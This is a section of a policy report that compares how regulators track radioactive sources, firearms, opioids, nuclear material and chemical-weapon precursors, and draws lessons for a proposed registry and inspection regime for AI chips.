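Governments already track several dangerous goods that have legitimate uses. American regulators follow radioactive sources, firearms and controlled drugs as they pass between private owners, much as BIS would follow exported chips. International inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material and chemical plants. These inspections are more like monitoring under a chip treaty, because the government itself may be the one breaking the rules.

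### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and check welds for flaws. A terrorist could scatter the same material with ordinary explosives, in a "dirty bomb". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts these sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 40 states oversee about 80,000 quantities of material in categories 1 and 2. Since January 2009, the owners of this material have had to report to the National Source Tracking System, a central database.

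The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources* requires a company to report by the end of the next business day whenever it makes, transfers, receives, dismantles or disposes of a tracked radioactive source. Nearly all these reports identify the source by maker, model and serial number. The sender gives an expected arrival date and the recipient files its own report, so a lost shipment appears as a transfer with no matching receipt. A company that discovers an error has five business days to correct it. Every January, each company must compare its stock with the database, resolve any differences and confirm by the end of the month that the record is right.

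This reporting takes very little time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 977 companies file 17,825 reports a year and spend 2,181 hours on them, or about seven minutes per report. If the world's 20.2 million AI chips were in eight-chip servers, each server was sold once every five years, and both parties reported each sale, they would file about a million reports a year. At seven minutes each, that would occupy roughly 60 full-time workers across the industry.

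Canada runs a similar system for radioactive sources and publishes the results. Owners must report a domestic transfer 24 hours beforehand, an export seven days beforehand and a receipt within two days. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025*, inspectors compared records with actual stock in 72 inspections and found 66 owners fully compliant. Most failures concerned the timing of reports. Thieves took four sources that year and owners lost another four, but all eight were in the two least dangerous categories, whose individual movements Canada does not track. Tracking probably helped prevent losses of the more dangerous sources, though owners also guard those more closely.

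The American tracking database leaves out category 3 material, which falls just below its threshold. Sellers of category 1 and 2 material must check a buyer's licence with the regulator or in an online system, but sellers of category 3 material can accept a copy of the licence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, set up shell companies, forged a licence and ordered category 3 material from two American vendors. Both vendors shipped it, and the investigators refused delivery at the last moment, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

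A buyer can also combine small purchases. Category 2 begins at ten times the amount that could cause permanent injury, so two category 3 orders of six times that amount each would make a category 2 quantity that no regulator had recorded. In an earlier test, in 2016, GAO used three fictitious companies with leased, empty premises. Regulators refused two of them, but the third obtained a real licence, which investigators altered to arrange purchases that together made a category 2 quantity.

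The forged licence failed when GAO tried to buy from one foreign company. The company asked the state regulator to confirm the licence, although American rules did not require it to, and the state recognised the fake and called the FBI.

The NRC has known about this gap since at least 2009, when its staff recommended tracking category 3 sources. The commissioners split two to two on the recommendation. A later proposal would have required sellers to verify category 3 licences, but the NRC dropped it in April 2024 after the commissioners were "unable to reach a decision" (Federal Register, 2024). GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) found that the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012. A bill to close the gap was introduced in Congress in February 2025 but had not advanced a year later.

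The NRC and GAO disagree about which harms to count. The NRC considers prompt deaths and radiation injuries, which a dirty bomb made with a category 3 quantity of radioactive material would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counts evacuation and clean-up, and cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million. A chip regulator will face the same disagreement about small clusters, and any threshold it sets will probably remain in force after the original reasons for it no longer apply.

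The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes to stop requiring owners to verify every week that their tracked category 2 material is still there. The commission reasons that crews use many devices containing this material daily and would notice a theft. This is sensible for devices in daily use but much less so for those in a storeroom. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 31 March 2027.

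### Firearms

American gun dealers must record the serial number of every firearm they acquire and sell, and keep a form signed by each buyer. The records stay with the dealer. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the maker which wholesaler bought it, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer for the buyer's name.

Congress has deliberately kept ATF from tracking most guns in a single database. Since fiscal 1979, spending laws have generally barred the agency from using its funds to centralise dealers' records, according to GAO's *ATF Compliance with Firearms Licensee Data Restrictions*. The statute on firearms rules, as published by FindLaw, forbids any regulation issued after the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 from setting up a registration system for guns, owners or sales. The Congressional Research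 Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* describes a similar ban on building a registry from background checks. A separate law does require owners to register machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons centrally.

Gun dealers that close must send their records to ATF, which held about 1.3 billion page images by June 2025, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). Staff can't search the images by name. For dealers still in business, ATF staff can search the electronic records of those that participate, on servers at the dealers' premises, according to a GAO review of ATF's databases.

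Although gun sale records are dispersed among dealers, ATF can usually trace a gun to its first buyer. In fiscal 2024 it did so in 464,325 of 614,995 traces, about three-quarters. But dealers' records don't cover later private sales, and in traces from 2017 to 2021 the median gun had been sold more than three years before police recovered it. ATF can therefore use these records to find out where a particular gun came from, but not who has guns now. A chip regulator with the same powers could trace a server found in Shenzhen, but it could not compare factory output with declared stock.

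ATF has proposed letting dealers destroy most records after 20 or 30 years, and deleting its own copies. The gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety objects in its *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) that this would destroy millions of records that investigators need. ATF's figures give the objection some weight, since 11% of successful traces in fiscal 2024 (49,920) relied on records more than 20 years old. Such a limit would be much easier to accept for a chip registry, because H100s will matter to hardly anyone in 2045.

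Dealers must report a missing gun within 48 hours of discovering the loss, according to ATF's *Reporting theft or loss of firearms*. ATF's *Firearm Thefts and Losses Updates and New Analysis* counts a gun as "lost" if a dealer recorded acquiring it but can't account for it, the same test as a chip balance. Dealers lost 45,346 guns from 2016 to 2020 and 27,450 from 2021 to 2023. Both totals average about 9,100 a year, so the reporting duty has revealed the losses but hasn't reduced them. Some of these losses are probably clerical errors.

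ATF rarely inspects firearms licensees. According to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, it made 8,472 compliance inspections that year. There were 77,755 licensees, excluding collectors, so the average one could expect an inspection about every nine years. Inspectors found no violations in 54% of cases and recommended revoking the licence in 1%. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns bought and sold.

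The same agency inspects explosives licensees about every three years and finds no violations in 83% of inspections. More frequent inspection may explain the difference, but explosives licensees may also have fewer transactions to record.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allows routine inspections of a gun dealer's records at most once in 12 months, so a dishonest dealer who has just been inspected knows that the next year is fairly safe. The number of inspectors has also fallen, from 857 in ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) to 722 a year later, and The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* calculates that inspections of dealers fell by 1,224.

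These figures also help show whether plans for chip inspections are realistic. ATF's 722 inspectors averaged 33 visits each in fiscal 2025, counting every kind of visit, including those to licence applicants and explosives stores. At that pace, visiting 3,360 smaller chip sites once a year would take about 100 inspectors, even if each worked alone.

### Controlled drugs

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) allows only registered companies, pharmacies and doctors to handle controlled drugs. Manufacturers and distributors report their transactions in the most tightly controlled drugs, including the main prescription opioids, to a database called ARCOS. The reports are due by the 15th of the month after each quarter ends, so the DEA may not learn of a sale on 1 January until 15 April. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. Pharmacies don't report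 their sales to ARCOS, but they must count their stock every two years and notify the DEA within one business day of discovering a theft or significant loss.

During the opioid epidemic, ARCOS worked well by the standards of most tracking systems. The companies reported about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, according to DEA data that The Washington Post obtained through a court case and published in 2019. The reports showed which distributor had sold to which pharmacy, and when.

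The Charleston Gazette-Mail reported in 2016 that wholesalers had sent almost 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That is about 31 pills a day for every resident. The pharmacy also had customers from elsewhere, but anyone who had divided its purchases by the town's population would have seen that something was wrong.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond and had not used its data systems effectively to detect diversion. The DEA had also raised production quotas for years while overdoses increased. In January 2020, GAO recommended that the DEA use algorithms more to find suspicious patterns in its data. Distributors could see their own sales to a pharmacy but not their competitors' until a 2018 law required the DEA to share totals with them.

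The data proved useful later as evidence in lawsuits against the industry, and in 2022 the three largest distributors finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion. The delay is an argument for a chip regulator to test every report automatically when it arrives. At 1.6 kW per chip with cooling, a company that buys 2,000 H100s needs 3.2 MW. If its declared site has a 500-kW connection, the registry should flag the purchase that day, and someone should be assigned to phone the company.

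### Nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Plant operators report to their government, which must notify the IAEA of any change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors then draw up the same kind of balance as for chips, and the IAEA calls any difference between the records and the measured stock "material unaccounted for".

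The IAEA bases its checks on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

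At a large plant, measurement errors can hide a lot of material. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the standard error of the balance is 1% of that, it is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss in a single yearly balance, with a 5% rate of false alarms, the loss must be about 3.3 standard errors:

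3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

Inspectors compare stock with records more often and use seals and cameras that reveal tampering. Ansari argues that because a determined state can break almost any protection, chips should likewise at least show when someone has broken theirs. Inspectors would have to return to check the seals, which is difficult to arrange for millions of chips.

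An accurate material balance can miss an undeclared programme, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material there. Meanwhile, Iraq was building undeclared plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

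Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work. Inspectors came about every six months, so Iraq might have had time to use the material before anyone noticed it was gone.

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to states' existing safeguards agreements. States that join must also declare places that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuge parts, and report exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states had a protocol in force by 2024. In its statement for 2022, the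 IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in just over 70 states. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

If a state's accounts don't add up, the IAEA can ask for an explanation, request a special inspection and eventually report it to the Security Council. None of these steps guarantees access. In 1992 the agency's chemical analyses indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA had detected the discrepancy, but North Korea still went on to test a bomb in 2006.

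### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, covers a large civilian industry by sorting chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 consists mostly of chemicals that can be made into weapons but that industry also uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in bulk. Governments collect figures from companies and submit yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

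The Chemical Weapons Convention sets higher thresholds for chemicals with more civilian uses. A plant must declare most Schedule 2 ingredients from one tonne a year and can be inspected above ten tonnes. For Schedule 3, the figures are 30 and 200 tonnes. The convention also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

The OPCW has aimed for 241 industry inspections a year, a number its member states negotiate. Nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so it inspects about 5% of them annually, although it visits Schedule 1 sites far more often. The host government gets one to five days' notice, depending on the chemicals involved. The OPCW can also compare what exporting and importing states report. These figures often differ, usually because governments apply different rules about what to count.

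Any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council within 12 hours can stop the inspection. The state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site. It can negotiate which rooms and papers the inspectors see. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, it must start logging vehicles that leave the site, so that it cannot quickly clear out the site.

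No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years. A state that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has insulted another government and made the next request harder. Defenders of the procedure reply that it may deter cheating even if nobody uses it. That is possible, but nobody can measure the effect, and the procedure becomes harder to use after decades without a request.

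Syria tested the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no challenge inspection took place. It joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. The OPCW's specialists doubted that the declaration was complete. By 2024 they had raised 26 questions about it and resolved only seven. In 2025, after the government fell, the OPCW said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. For ten years, the inspectors had lacked the access they needed to prove that the declaration was incomplete.

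### How far the comparison with chips holds

Chips are easier to count than the other goods in this section, except perhaps guns, because each chip has a serial number and a few companies make nearly all of them. Guns also have serial numbers, but more than 21,000 American manufacturers are licensed to make them. The best model for a chip registry is the tracking system for radioactive sources, in which both parties to a transfer report it by the next day and records are reconciled every year. A chip regulator should also copy GAO's tests by placing a few undercover orders to find out whether distributors will sell servers to a shell company with a forged licence.

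The nuclear comparison is least helpful for finding hidden sites, where chip monitoring most needs help. Plutonium gives off radiation, and uranium enrichment leaves particles that an inspector can collect on a cloth years later. Border detectors can find a radioactive source inside a closed lorry. A switched-off server emits nothing and looks like any other computer on an X-ray. If an owner removes 300 chips the day before a visit, the empty room contains no trace of what the chips computed. A challenge inspection that gives inspectors access only after five days would therefore be much less useful for chips, unless the inspectors could watch the exits from the first hour.

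Chips also lose their value quickly. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so any left unaccounted for in the 1970s is still dangerous. At the current rate of improvement, a chip hidden today will in five years need ten times as much electricity as a new one to do the same work. Old gaps in a chip registry therefore matter less with time, though better algorithms counteract this by letting old chips do more. Fast depreciation also gives smugglers and thieves a reason to put chips to work within weeks, so a reporting system as slow as ARCOS would be a poor choice.

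None of the five other systems has a close parallel to the remote use of chips. Someone who wants to use plutonium, a rifle or a bottle of pills has to obtain it first, whereas a company can rent a chip that never leaves its declared address. A chip regulator therefore has to rely on cloud providers' customer checks and billing records.

Most AI chips do ordinary civilian work. Finding sarin in a factory is close to proof of a crime, and Iraq's hidden enrichment plants left little doubt about their purpose. An undeclared room with 24 H100s might belong to a smuggler or to a university department unaware of the rules, and the hardware would look the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide than nuclear safeguards because it allows for a mostly harmless industry and focuses on quantity. But its thresholds rest on chemistry that changes slowly, whereas the number of chips needed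 to pose a danger falls every year.

The table sets the five systems beside the arrangements for AI chips, most of which are still proposals.

| Goods | What officials count | Who reports, and how fast | How officials check | What a gap triggers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive sources (US) | Single sources in categories 1 and 2 | Both parties, by the next business day | Matching reports; yearly reconciliation; inspections | Correction within five business days of discovery | Cheap and current, but undercover buyers got category 3 material with a forged licence |
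| Firearms (US) | Guns by serial number, in dealers' own records | Dealers record sales; they report thefts and losses within 48 hours | Traces; an inspection about every nine years | Police report, sometimes an inspection | Three-quarters of traces reach a first buyer; about 9,100 guns lost a year |
| Controlled drugs (US) | Quantities in each transaction | Makers and distributors, each quarter; thefts within one business day | Data analysis; audits | Investigation or loss of registration | Good data on opioids, little timely action |
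| Nuclear material | Kilograms, in significant quantities | Governments, within 30 days of the month's end | Material balance, seals, cameras, particle samples | Questions, special inspection, Security Council | Strong on declared material; missed Iraq's hidden plants before 1991 |
| Chemicals | Tonnes per plant, by schedule | Governments, yearly | About 241 industry inspections a year | Questions, then a challenge inspection | No challenge inspection in 28 years; Syria's declaration incomplete |
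| AI chips | Single chips by serial number, where a registry exists | Proposals range from 14 days before a transfer to a month after | Attestation, timed signals, visits | Proposed: an explanation, a visit, then a presumption of diversion | No public registry of all chips; an estimated 466,000 smuggled to China in 2024–25 |
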